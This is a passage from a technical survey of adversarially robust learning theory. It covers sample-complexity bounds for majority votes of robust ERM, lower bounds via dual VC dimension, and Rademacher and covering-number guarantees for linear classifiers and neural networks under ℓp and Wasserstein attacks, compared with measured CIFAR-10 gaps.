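It remains to show that the vote also does well on new data. About V* of the classifiers, chosen at random, are enough to preserve the majority, so the final vote depends on only about V·V* training examples. Suppose that we can rebuild a classifier from j of the n examples and that it makes no robust error on any of the n. The other n − j examples act as a test set, and a union bound over the n^j ways to choose the j examples gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

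R(f̂) ≤ ( j ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − j).

With j of order V·V*, the learner needs about V·V*/τ examples to reach a robust risk of τ, up to a logarithmic factor and a term in δ. For V = 10, V·V* can be as large as 20,470. The learner also needs about n^V calls to RERM and about n^(V·V*) further computing time. If no classifier in the class has robust risk 0, the number of examples grows like V·V*/τ², with more logarithmic factors.

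The 2019 theorem settled which classes are learnable for every attack, and the 2026 results improve its rate by replacing V·V* with V.

### Why a vote is harder to attack

Let f_S be the classifier that RERM fits to a random sample S. Its expected robust risk is

E over (X, Y) of [ E over S of [ max over z in U(X) of 1{ f_S(z) ≠ Y } ] ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum is inside the average over S, so the attacker can choose z after seeing f_S. In the hard class, the attacker simply moves the example to an exceptional input of whichever classifier RERM returned, and the expected robust risk does not go to zero.

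Montasser, in August 2026, swapped the maximum and the average:

E over (X, Y) of [ max over z in U(X) of P over S ( f_S(z) ≠ Y ) ].

Now the attacker has to choose a single z to use against the classifiers learned from all possible samples. An attack on a majority vote also needs a single z, because the vote is wrong at z only if at least half of its members are wrong there. In the hard class, different classifiers have different exceptional inputs, so few of them are wrong at any one z.

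The swapped quantity is small for every class of finite VC dimension if some member has robust risk 0. Suppose we choose, independently of the sample, a rule φ that moves each input x to one allowed perturbation φ(x). The problem is then ordinary classification. The functions f(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most V, and RERM's output classifies every training example correctly after φ moves it, so standard results bound its error.

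The argument holds for every fixed φ, including the rule that sends each x to the perturbation that the largest share of the f_S misclassify. (If no perturbation attains the maximum, a rule that comes arbitrarily close is enough.) This rule counts as fixed because it depends on the distribution of samples but not on any particular sample. Montasser concludes that the square of this largest share, averaged over (X, Y), is at most a constant times V/n. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an example has a perturbation that at least half of the f_S misclassify is also at most a constant times V/n.

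A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser creates others by bagging, a method that fits the same learner to many random resamples and combines the results. For each member of the vote, the algorithm picks a length t at random between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. With about V* + log(1/δ) members, the majority vote satisfies

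R(f̂) ≤ C (V + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ in the realizable case, for a universal constant C. The dual VC dimension affects the number of RERM runs but no longer the number of examples.

### Counting the mistakes of binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September 2026, using a different resampling method and an elementary proof. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability one half and runs RERM on those that remain. The exact version runs RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote.

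The proof bounds the number of leave-one-out mistakes. It starts with a sample of n examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust error. For each example i, it forms the vote from the other n − 1 examples and tests that vote on example i. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote makes a robust error. For each of these, the proof fixes one perturbation zᵢ that the vote misclassifies, called the witness. The claim is that q is at most 60V, whatever the attack sets are.

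1. Take one of the q mistakes, on example i. Half of the 2ⁿ subsets omit i, and these are the ones that took part in the vote. At least half of their classifiers are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ.

2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. Let g be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong at q/5 or more of them. No classifier can be wrong at more than q witnesses, so q/4 ≤ gq + (1 − g)q/5. Solving for g gives g ≥ 1/16.

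3. Each classifier produces one pattern of right and wrong answers at the witnesses. By Sauer's lemma, which bounds the number of patterns that a class of VC dimension V can produce, there are at most (eq/V)^V patterns when q ≥ V. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least 2ⁿ / (16(eq/V)^V) different subsets.

4. If a subset contains example i, RERM makes no robust error on that example, so its classifier is correct at zᵢ. A subset that produces the pattern in step 3 must therefore omit every example whose witness the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets omit them all.

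5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V.

The left side of the last inequality grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. For V = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, and for larger V it fails whenever q ≥ 60V. Hence q is at most 60V. (When V = 0, the class has only one classifier and makes no mistakes.)

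In a random sample, each example is equally likely to be one of the mistakes. The expected robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60V/n. With V = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.06. The constant 60 is loose for larger V. At V = 10, the inequality in step 5 already fails at q = 35V, which lowers the bound to 0.035.

Step 4 is the only step that uses RERM's robustness, and it requires RERM to be exact. If adversarial training fails to find a harmful perturbation of a training example, a classifier trained on a subset containing that example can still misclassify that perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

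To turn the bound on the expectation into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner forms a vote from the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, then takes the majority of these votes. This majority has robust risk of order (V + ln(1/δ))/n, as in Montasser's theorem. Running RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, but about V* + log(n/δ) random subsets for each t are enough. These runs can be done in parallel, whereas rounds of boosting must be done in sequence.

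### The optimal rate when every classifier makes errors

In the agnostic case, the best classifier in the class may make robust errors. Step 4 then fails because RERM may misclassify examples it was trained on. A fixed majority threshold is also too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use the share of votes for +1 as a score. They average the scores from samples of different lengths within the first two thirds of the data, then use the last third to choose the threshold above which the learner predicts +1.

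The new proof compares errors on a random subset of the examples with errors on the omitted ones. Let r be the fewest robust errors any classifier in the class makes on the whole sample. On the kept examples, RERM does at least as well as that classifier, so it makes at most r/2 errors there on average. The number of errors on omitted examples minus the number on kept ones is a sum with random signs. Rademacher complexity bounds its average by a constant times √(Vq), where q is now the number of examples that count towards the total.

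This term could grow with the sample. To prevent that, the proof ignores the first α units of loss on each example, which subtracts αq from the total. The difference between a multiple of √(Vq) and αq is never more than a constant times V/α, so the total leave-one-out loss is at most r plus that amount. Choosing α at the end of the proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ R* + C [ √( R*(V + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (V + ln(1/δ)) / n ],

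where R* is the lowest robust risk in the class. The learner does not need to know R*, V or α.

The factor R* inside the square root, the first-order refinement, makes the bound move smoothly from the slow rate to the fast rate as the best classifier improves. If V = 10 and n = 10,000, and we ignore constants and the term in δ, the excess is about 0.021 for R* = 0.4, about 0.004 for R* = 0.01, and 0.001 for R* = 0. Without the refinement, it would be about 0.032 in all three cases. Montasser's agnostic bound lacks the refinement and has an extra factor of log² n next to V.

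No learner can improve on the new bounds by more than a constant factor for every attack, because an attack of radius 0 turns the problem into ordinary classification, where matching lower bounds already exist. So over all distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant. (Lower bounds for Gaussian data, under which robustness does cost more, concern particular families of distributions and do not contradict this.)

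### How many RERMs the vote needs

Without an attack, a majority vote of only three empirical risk minimisers is an optimal learner. Montasser proves that robust learning can require far more minimisers. For every V and every sample size, there is a class with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 that defeats any learner making fewer than V* calls to RERM. On some realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. With V = 10, 2,046 calls may not be enough.

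For example, V* is 3 when V = 1, so suppose the learner has made two calls, which returned the classifiers A and B. The class also contains a target classifier with robust risk 0, which neither call returned. The attacker can use the following two inputs.

| Input | Label from A | Label from B | Label from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| z′ | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A and B give the same labels to z as to z′, so the learner cannot tell from them which input should get +1. The construction hides the answer by shuffling the inputs at random in many separate blocks, most of which contain no training examples. The attacker moves a test example with label +1 to z and one with label −1 to z′. Whatever labels the learner gives the two inputs, it is wrong about half the time.

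In general, for every set of at most 2^V − 1 classifiers, the class has an input that singles out that set. If the learner has at most 2(2^V − 1) = V* − 1 classifiers, we can split them into two sets, each within that limit, and find a pair of inputs like z and z′.

The bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. At constant confidence, it matches the upper bound of about V* + log(1/δ) calls, so the dual VC dimension is the right measure of how much computation these learners need. For half-spaces, the number of calls is modest because V* is close to V.

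### When a proper learner is enough

A majority vote of classifiers from a class usually falls outside the class, but a member of the class can sometimes approximate it, and the projection number κ measures how closely. It is the smallest integer, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, possibly with repeats, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/κ of them dissent.

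If κ is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri can replace the vote over subsets by such a member. When this member is wrong at a witness, at least a share 1/κ of the classifiers in the vote must be wrong there too. Steps 1 to 5 then work with 1/κ in place of one half, and the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most of order κV log κ. After a final selection step on separate data, this gives a proper learner with robust risk of order

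( κV log κ + log(1/δ) ) / n

in the realizable case. The best earlier bound of this kind, from 2020, had a factor κ² and covered only ordinary classification.

The hard class is an example where κ is large. In the construction for sample size n, every classifier has inputs where all the others disagree with it. If each classifier has one vote, every classifier therefore contradicts the majority at some input where it is the only dissenter. So κ is at least the number of classifiers, which is 3 for n = 1, 15 for n = 2 and 3,003 for n = 5. In the combined class κ is infinite, as it must be if no proper learner works.

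### Attacks with finitely many options

Before 2026, researchers also looked for restrictions on the attack that would reduce the number of examples needed. One restriction is that each U(x) contains at most K inputs. With this restriction, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved in 2018 that about V·K log K / τ² examples suffice in the agnostic case, and their analysis covers RERM.

A counting argument shows why the dependence on K can be much weaker. The perturbations of n examples are at most nK inputs, which the class can label in at most (enK/V)^V ways. These labels determine which examples suffer robust errors. To produce all 2ⁿ error patterns, the class would need

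2ⁿ ≤ (enK/V)^V,

which limits n to order V log K. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at most of this order, and uniform convergence holds again.

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence on K to roughly log K, but only for their improper learner, and they did not know whether RERM could match it. According to Montasser, Attias and colleagues showed that it can in a 2022 version of their work, which proves a bound of about V log K / τ for a single run of RERM in the realizable case. The log K factor cannot be removed for proper learners in general, because they can need at least log K examples on the hard class.

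Voting removes the dependence on K, giving Montasser's bound of V/τ. This matters when K is large. If an attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image by one unit, K can be 3^3072, and its natural logarithm is about 3,375.

The factor reappears in a different form if the learner has no access to RERM. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro built a robust learner that calls only a non-robust one. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and they proved that this growth is unavoidable.

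### Comparing with a slightly stronger attack

Another way to make the problem easier is to weaken the benchmark, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner did in 2023 when they introduced learning with tolerance. The attacker still has radius ε, but the guarantee compares the learner's error with the lowest error any classifier in the class achieves under an attack of radius (1 + γ)ε, for some γ > 0. This benchmark is easier to match because the larger radius can only raise that lowest error.

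With tolerance, the number of examples no longer grows exponentially with V. The best such bound before 2026 came from *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), also by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner. The bound's main term is V·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/τ, up to logarithmic factors. Here d·log(1 + 1/γ) corresponds to log K, because it is about the logarithm of the number of points in a grid with spacing γε that covers a ball of radius ε. With d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, it is about 7,400.

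The 2025 paper proves that, even with tolerance, fully proper learners can fail for classes of VC dimension 1, although almost proper learners succeed. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues showed in 2023 that a tolerant version of RERM works for bounded attack sets in d dimensions if the class also satisfies geometric regularity conditions. Any such condition has to exclude the hard class, in which a classifier can give −1 at a single point and +1 everywhere around it. A learner that checks a fine grid of perturbations would miss that point, even though the attacker would find it.

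Montasser's theorem gives a rate of V/τ without tolerance, and this rate doesn't depend on d or γ, so the theorem supersedes the earlier sample bounds for tolerant learning in the realizable case. Tolerance and regularity are still useful for learners that must output a single classifier, because the new theorem requires a vote.

### The optimal rate for one class and one attack

The rate V/n is optimal if the learner must be ready for any attack. For a particular class F and perturbation map U, far fewer examples may be enough. In an extreme case, F contains every classifier and the attacker can replace any input with any other. V is then infinite, but only constant classifiers can be robust, so in the realizable case one example is enough to show which constant to choose.

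*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a less extreme example. The class consists of half-spaces through the origin in infinitely many dimensions, and the attacker can change all but d of the coordinates at will. V is again infinite, but a learner can ignore the attacked coordinates and learn a half-space in the other d, which takes a number of examples proportional to d.

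Voting over RERMs cannot be optimal for every such pair because it is a local method, meaning that it uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that every local learner can fail where a learner that knows the whole map needs no data. For each whole number j, they take an upper point (j, 1) with label +1, a lower point (j, −1) with label −1, and a midpoint (j, 0) that the class may label either way. A coin flip determines whether the attacker can reach the midpoint from the upper or the lower point. A learner that knows the map can label every midpoint correctly, but a local learner has to guess the labels of midpoints for values of j it has not seen, and for some map its expected robust risk is at least 1/6.

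The same paper gives a learner that is close to optimal for every pair. The learner uses a graph in which each vertex is a set of n labelled examples that some classifier in F labels robustly. An edge joins two sets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and the attacker can move both to the same input z. Given only the shared examples and z, the learner cannot tell which set is the true one, so predicting a label for z means choosing a direction for the edge. The learner chooses directions so that no vertex has many examples with outgoing edges, because each such example is a possible leave-one-out mistake. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n examples.

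The graph also defines a dimension D, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph, however we direct its edges, has a vertex where at least n/3 of the examples have outgoing edges. In the realizable case, the optimal number of examples is at least of order D/τ, and exceeds that order by at most a factor of log²(D/τ) and a term in δ. Montasser's 2026 analysis proves that D is at most a constant times V, which Montasser and colleagues had conjectured in 2022.

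The rate for a fixed pair is therefore known up to logarithmic factors in terms of D. But D is hard to work out, because the graph can be infinite and the definition involves every way of directing its edges. Montasser and colleagues proposed a simpler quantity, the full-degree dimension, which is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, at every vertex, an edge for each of the n examples. Without an attack, it equals V. They conjectured that it determines the optimal number of examples up to factors that depend only on τ and δ, and Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed this as an open problem in September 2026.

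## Surrogate losses: how the attack norm and dimension enter the bound

For linear classifiers, the guarantee for the robust 0-1 risk depends on the dimension d but not on the attack. In practice, learners minimise a surrogate loss, and the standard bounds for surrogates depend on the radius and norm of the attack. These bounds measure a class by the size of its weights rather than their number, so they can be much smaller than √(d/n). They are sharp up to a constant factor for linear classifiers. For neural networks of realistic size, all the bounds below are too loose to guarantee anything.

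### A margin bound under attack

Now let f(x) be any real-valued score whose sign is the predicted label. If a surrogate loss decreases as the margin y f(x) grows, the attacker maximises it by making the margin as small as the attack allows, as with linear scores.

A convenient surrogate for theory is the ramp loss. It equals 1 for margins of 0 or less, falls linearly, and reaches 0 at a margin of ρ. It is never below the 0-1 loss, so a bound on the worst-case ramp loss is also a bound on the robust risk R(f). Let R̂_ρ(f) be the average worst-case ramp loss over the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class F satisfies

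R(f) ≤ R̂_ρ(f) + (2/ρ) Rad(F_ε) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here F_ε contains, for each f in F, the function that maps an example to its smallest margin under attack. The Rademacher complexity of F_ε on the sample, Rad(F_ε), is the adversarial Rademacher complexity of F. The factor 1/ρ comes from a contraction lemma. The slope of the ramp is at most 1/ρ, so applying the ramp to the margins multiplies their complexity by at most 1/ρ.

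The bound holds for any distribution, provided the draws are independent and we fix F and ρ before seeing the data. A larger ρ shrinks the complexity term but raises the training term, because more examples then have a margin below ρ.

### The extra term for linear classifiers

Take linear scores w·x with no threshold, and limit the weights to ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W in some ℓp norm. The attacker has an ℓr ball of radius ε. By the dual-norm identity, the smallest margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖*, so

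Rad(F_ε) = average over signs of the largest value of w·u − εv‖w‖*,

where u = (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = (1/n) Σ σᵢ. The attack enters only through v, the average of n random signs.

The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so we can treat the two parts separately. The first part gives the ordinary complexity Rad(F). In the second part, the best choice is w = 0 when v is positive. When v is negative, the best choice is the w with the largest dual norm in the class, which we call D, and this contributes ε|v|D. By symmetry, v is negative at most half the time, and the average of |v| is at most 1/√n. Therefore

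Rad(F_ε) ≤ Rad(F) + εD / (2√n), with D = W · max( 1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) ).

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proved a bound of this form for ℓ∞ attacks. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended it to every attack norm and obtained the constant above. The table gives D/W, the factor by which the dimension multiplies the extra term.

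| Attack norm | Weights limited in ℓ1 | Weights limited in ℓ2 | Weights limited in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d | d |

The dimension factor disappears exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. The remaining term, εW/(2√n), vanishes only when ε = 0.

Both papers also prove lower bounds. Awasthi and colleagues show that Rad(F_ε) is at least the larger of Rad(F) and εD/(2√2·√n). The proof uses two symmetries: flipping all the random signs does not change their distribution, and the class contains −w whenever it contains w. We can therefore write Rad(F_ε) with either sign in front of either part, and averaging two such versions cancels whichever part we choose. The upper bound is at most about 2.4 times this lower bound, so no better analysis of this complexity could remove the power of d.

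These results suggest limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights when the attack is ℓ∞. In experiments on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty could reduce the gap between robust training and test error. But for the same W, the class in the first column of the table is smaller than the class in the second. A weight vector with d equal entries and Euclidean length 1 has ℓ1 norm √d, so an ℓ1 class contains it only if W is at least √d, and the bound then depends on the dimension through W. The ℓ1 limit helps when a classifier with few large weights can separate the data. Even then, the usual bound on the ordinary complexity Rad(F) for ℓ1 classes contains a factor √(ln(2d)).

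### A worked case with image-sized inputs

For 32-by-32 colour images, d = 3,072. If the weights have Euclidean length at most 1, their dual norm (here the ℓ1 norm) is at most √3072 ≈ 55.4, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 ≈ 0.031 can lower a margin by at most about 1.74. A Euclidean attack of the same radius can lower it by at most about 0.031.

To see the effect on the guarantee, suppose that ρ = 1, δ = 0.05, and there are 50,000 images, each with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 and so a Euclidean norm of 27.7.

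| Part of the bound | ℓ∞ attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complexity, 2 Rad(F) | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Extra term, εD/√n | 0.0078 | 0.0001 |
| Confidence term | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Total added to the training loss | 0.274 | 0.266 |

The √d factor is unavoidable, but it adds less than 0.01 here because the images have much larger norms than the perturbations. The attack raises the bound mainly through the training term. If a unit weight vector has entries of equal magnitude, an example needs an ordinary margin of at least 2.74 to have zero ramp loss under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 1.03 under the Euclidean one. If the unit weight vector uses a single pixel, the required margin is 1.03 under both attacks.

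### The linear loss has a closed-form minimiser

For most surrogates a computer has to find the minimiser, but Dobriban and colleagues give a formula for the linear loss ℓ(z) = −z under ℓ∞ attacks, with no threshold and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Let μ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ be the average of the inputs after multiplying each by its label. The empirical robust risk is then

−w·μ̂ + ε‖w‖₁.

The best w gives each weight the sign of the matching coordinate of μ̂, so it maximises Σ |wⱼ|(|μ̂ⱼ| − ε). Coordinates with |μ̂ⱼ| ≤ ε cannot raise this sum, so they get weight 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the other weights should have magnitudes proportional to |μ̂ⱼ| − ε. The solution therefore soft-thresholds μ̂, moving each coordinate towards 0 by ε and stopping at 0, then rescales the result to length 1.

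If μ̂ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.2, soft-thresholding gives (0.3, −0.1, 0), and rescaling gives about (0.95, −0.32, 0). The third coordinate becomes zero because an attacker can reverse its average contribution. The formula requires no assumptions about the distribution.

Soft-thresholding two vectors never moves them further apart, so an error in μ̂ does not grow at this step, but it can grow in the rescaling. When ε is close to the largest |μ̂ⱼ|, the thresholded vector is short, and a small error can change its direction a lot. Once ε exceeds every |μ̂ⱼ|, the minimiser is w = 0 and the classifier's output does not depend on its input.

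Dobriban and colleagues also compared the linear loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), in a simulation, and concluded that the choice of loss matters. The simulation does use Gaussian data, with two equally likely classes in five dimensions and class means whose coordinates are all ±1/2. They trained robust classifiers on samples of increasing size and measured how much each classifier's population robust risk exceeded its ordinary risk. This difference stayed large under the linear loss as n grew, but fell under the hinge loss for every ε they tried.

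The difference in this simulation is between two population risks, so it is not a generalisation gap and need not shrink to zero. For ε below one half, the population minimisers for both losses point in the same direction, with equal weight on all five coordinates. With unit variance and ε = 0.3, that classifier has robust risk 0.33 and ordinary risk 0.13. At such radii, both losses lead to the same classifier given enough data, so the contrast between them concerns their behaviour on finite samples.

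### Neural networks: bounding a maximum without a formula

The √d factor persists for neural networks, even though their smallest margin under attack has no simple formula and finding it means optimising a non-convex function over the ball. Two ReLU units, which output max(t, 0), can reproduce a linear score because max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the product of the layers' spectral norms is allowed to be as large as B, the class of ReLU networks contains every linear score with weights of Euclidean length up to B/2, so it is at least as complex as that linear class.

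Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity of these networks under ℓ∞ attacks is at least a constant times B(x̄ + ε√d)/√n, where x̄ is the root-mean-square norm of the training inputs. Without an attack, bounds based on weight norms grow only logarithmically with the dimension.

The first upper bounds replaced the worst-case loss with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh did this in 2018 with a function transformation that carries the maximisation through the network layer by layer. This in effect allows different perturbations on different paths through the network, although a real attacker must choose one. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two units, x + 5 and 5 − x, both positive for inputs near 0. The score is 10 for every such x, so no small attack can change it. If each unit instead receives its own worst perturbation of size at most ε, the calculated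 score drops to 10 − 2ε. According to Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, this gap grows exponentially with depth.

Yin and colleagues instead used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution bounds the worst-case loss of a network with one hidden layer. Their bound has no explicit power of d if the first layer has a bounded ℓ1 norm. Both replacements overestimate the loss, so they still give valid guarantees for the robust risk, but the training term may be large even for a network that is robust on every training example.

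Awasthi and colleagues bounded the original loss directly for one hidden layer of m units. The complexity includes the same factor max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) as in the linear case, multiplied by another factor of about √(dm). Choosing the right weight norm removes the first factor but not the √(dm) factor.

Mustafa and colleagues extended the direct approach to any depth and to attacks that do not simply add a vector to the input. They assume that the loss changes at a bounded rate as the perturbation changes. The argument has three steps:

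1. Cover the attack set with a fine grid, so that every perturbation is close to a grid point.
2. Replace each training example with one copy for every grid point. The worst-case loss is now close to a maximum over finitely many ordinary losses.
3. Apply a bound on the covering number of the ordinary loss class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member on these points.

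The number of points in a d-dimensional grid is exponential in d, but the logarithm of the covering number grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, which is linear in d. The final bound contains the square root of the log covering number, and hence a factor of √d. The log K factor for attacks with K options arises in the same way.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, their bound contains a second √d, because a perturbation with entries of size ε can have Euclidean length ε√d. This factor disappears for Euclidean attacks. The factor from the grid depends on the dimension of the attack set, which may be far below d. For example, an attacker who can only rotate or shear an image chooses four numbers, so the bound depends on d only through logarithms. The bound also grows only logarithmically with the number of label classes K, whereas the multi-class bound of Yin and colleagues grows as K^(3/2).

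### Faster rates for smooth losses

All these bounds shrink like 1/√n. Mustafa and colleagues obtain a faster rate for losses that flatten out as they approach zero, such as a smoothed version of the ramp. When such a loss is small, a slight change in the scores barely changes it. The classifiers with low training loss therefore form a class of low complexity, and the proof needs uniform convergence only over that class.

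Let R̂ be the empirical worst-case smooth loss. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess of the population loss over R̂ is at most

√(R̂·A/n) + A/n,

where A measures the complexity of the class. The rate is 1/n if R̂ = 0 and returns to 1/√n if R̂ stays at a constant level. The bound has the same form as the agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri for majority votes, except that the training loss takes the place of the best robust risk in the class.

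The condition R̂ = 0 is strict because it requires every training example to keep a margin of ρ under every allowed perturbation. Even when it holds, the numerical factors in the leading 1/n term multiply to about 16 million for ρ = 1. The complexity A also grows in proportion to d for a fixed Euclidean attack, and faster for an ℓ∞ attack. The theorem therefore shows how the error falls with n but gives no useful bound for a dataset of 50,000 images.

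### Attempts to remove width and dimension

Awasthi and colleagues proposed replacing √(dm) with a quantity that depends on the data. Each training example, at its worst perturbation, activates some hidden units and not others. They group examples that have the same activation pattern, and the new bound contains the square root of the number of groups. If many examples share a pattern, this can be much smaller than √(dm). If every example has its own pattern, there are n groups, and the factor √n cancels the 1/√n in the bound. Under extra assumptions, they sketch an argument that the number of groups is at most m raised to a power of order 1/ε². For a Euclidean attack of radius 8/255, 1/ε² is about 1,000, so this limit is too large to be useful.

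*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity can be bounded independently of the network's width and depth and the diameter of the data. Its central theorem bounds this difference by 1/√n times the largest increase in loss that an attack can cause at any training point. For a network, the product of the layer norms limits this increase.

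The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is the hard class of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, which has one classifier for each error pattern on n points. Without an attack, every classifier has loss 0 on these points, so the ordinary complexity is 0. Under attack, the losses can form every pattern of zeros and ones, so the complexity, which is the average best match to n random signs, is 1/2. The attack raises the loss by at most 1, so the theorem would limit the difference between the two complexities to 1/√n, which is less than 1/2 when n > 4.

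The proof goes wrong where it replaces the increase in loss at each point with the largest increase at any point. The contraction principle it cites does not allow this when the increases depend on the classifier. The step is harmless for linear scores, because an attack lowers the margin by the same ε‖w‖* everywhere, and the linear bounds that Chu recovers are correct. For networks, the reduction can vary from point to point. Replacing the isolated errors with gentle slopes gives a similar counterexample among Lipschitz functions, so a correct bound for networks would have to use more of their structure than the Lipschitz constant. The claim that the bound need not depend on width and depth remains unproved.

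### Attacks on the whole distribution

Another line of work limits how far the attacker can move the whole distribution instead of how far it can move each input. This distributional attacker may choose any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the true one. The Wasserstein distance of order s between two distributions is the smallest average of (distance moved)^s over all ways of moving one onto the other, raised to the power 1/s. Labels stay fixed if changing one counts as moving an infinite distance.

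When s = ∞, the attack is the ordinary one, in which no point may move further than ε. When s is finite, ε limits only an average of the distances moved. With s = 1 and ε = 8/255, the attacker could leave 97% of the images unchanged and move the other 3% by a distance of 1. A finite-order attacker can do everything an ordinary attacker of the same radius can do, so any guarantee against the finite-order attacker also covers the ordinary one, but it may be far too pessimistic. If the loss grows like the distance raised to a power greater than s, the attacker can make the expected loss infinite by moving a tiny share of the data very far, as Chu shows for regression losses.

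Lee and Raginsky (2018) studied fixed Wasserstein budgets of finite order. An and Gao, in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (2021), point out that Lee and Raginsky's bound is mostly useful when the radius is not very small, whereas adversarial attacks usually have a tiny radius. Many other Wasserstein theorems, including several of An and Gao's, let the radius shrink with n and bound the ordinary risk. These results use robustness to prevent overfitting and do not cover an attack of fixed size.

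For a fixed radius and s = ∞, An and Gao use the approximation

worst-case loss ≈ loss + ε · (dual norm of the gradient).

The resulting bound on the gap between empirical and population robust risk has three parts: the usual bound for the losses without an attack, ε times a similar bound for the gradient norms, and a remainder from the approximation. For a linear score, the gradient is w everywhere, so the second part gives the εD/√n term and the approximation is exact.

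With a curved loss, the remainder does not shrink as n grows. It contains the term hε², where h bounds how fast the gradient changes. For the logistic loss with weights of unit Euclidean norm, h is 1/4 under a Euclidean attack and can be d/4 under an ℓ∞ attack. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, hε² is about 0.0002 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks, add another remainder that depends on how many data points lie near a kink. The method therefore gives a useful guarantee only when the loss is nearly linear across the attack set.

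### Predicted and measured gaps

The robust generalisation gap of a real network can be large. Yin and colleagues cite a residual network trained with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images, a gap of 49 percentage points. Both figures may be too high, because the search for perturbations can miss some that cause errors.

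The next table evaluates four of the bounds at n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255. The image norms are the same as before, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and all weight limits are set to 1. A bound is vacuous if it allows a robust risk of 1 or more.

| Source and class | Added to the training loss at ρ = 1 | When it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, linear, two classes | 0.27 | ρ above 0.26 |
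| Yin and colleagues, linear, ten classes | 8.3 | ρ above 8.5 |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 100 hidden units, two classes | 9.8 | never |
| Mustafa and colleagues, linear, ten classes | about 290C | never, unless C is below about 0.2 |

A larger ρ reduces the values in the middle column, so that column alone does not show whether a bound is vacuous. An informative bound also needs a low enough training loss. For the network with 100 hidden units, increasing ρ cannot make the bound informative. The network's ℓ1 weight limits keep every score between −1 and 1, so for ρ above 1 the training loss is at least 1 − 1/ρ. The complexity term adds about 9.7/ρ, so the total always exceeds 1. Under these limits, the bound would need about 4.7 million images before it could fall below 1.

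The constant C in the last row is unspecified, but the proof starts from an integral with a factor of 24, so C is unlikely to be small enough. The version for deep networks is even looser, because with L layers of spectral norm 1 it has an additional factor of at least L√L, which is about 76 for 18 layers.

If a class contains the CIFAR-10 network above, any valid uniform bound for that class and sample must allow a gap of at least 0.49, so better constants would not fully solve the problem.

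Robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter documented in 2020, makes this limitation clearer. They found that stopping adversarial training early gave better robust accuracy than training to the end. The early and late networks can belong to the same class, and then they have the same complexity term. The bound is then lower for the late network, which has the lower training loss, even though that network does worse on new data. A bound could be lower for the early network only if it included a property that changes during training, such as the size of the weights, and that property grew enough to outweigh the fall in training loss.

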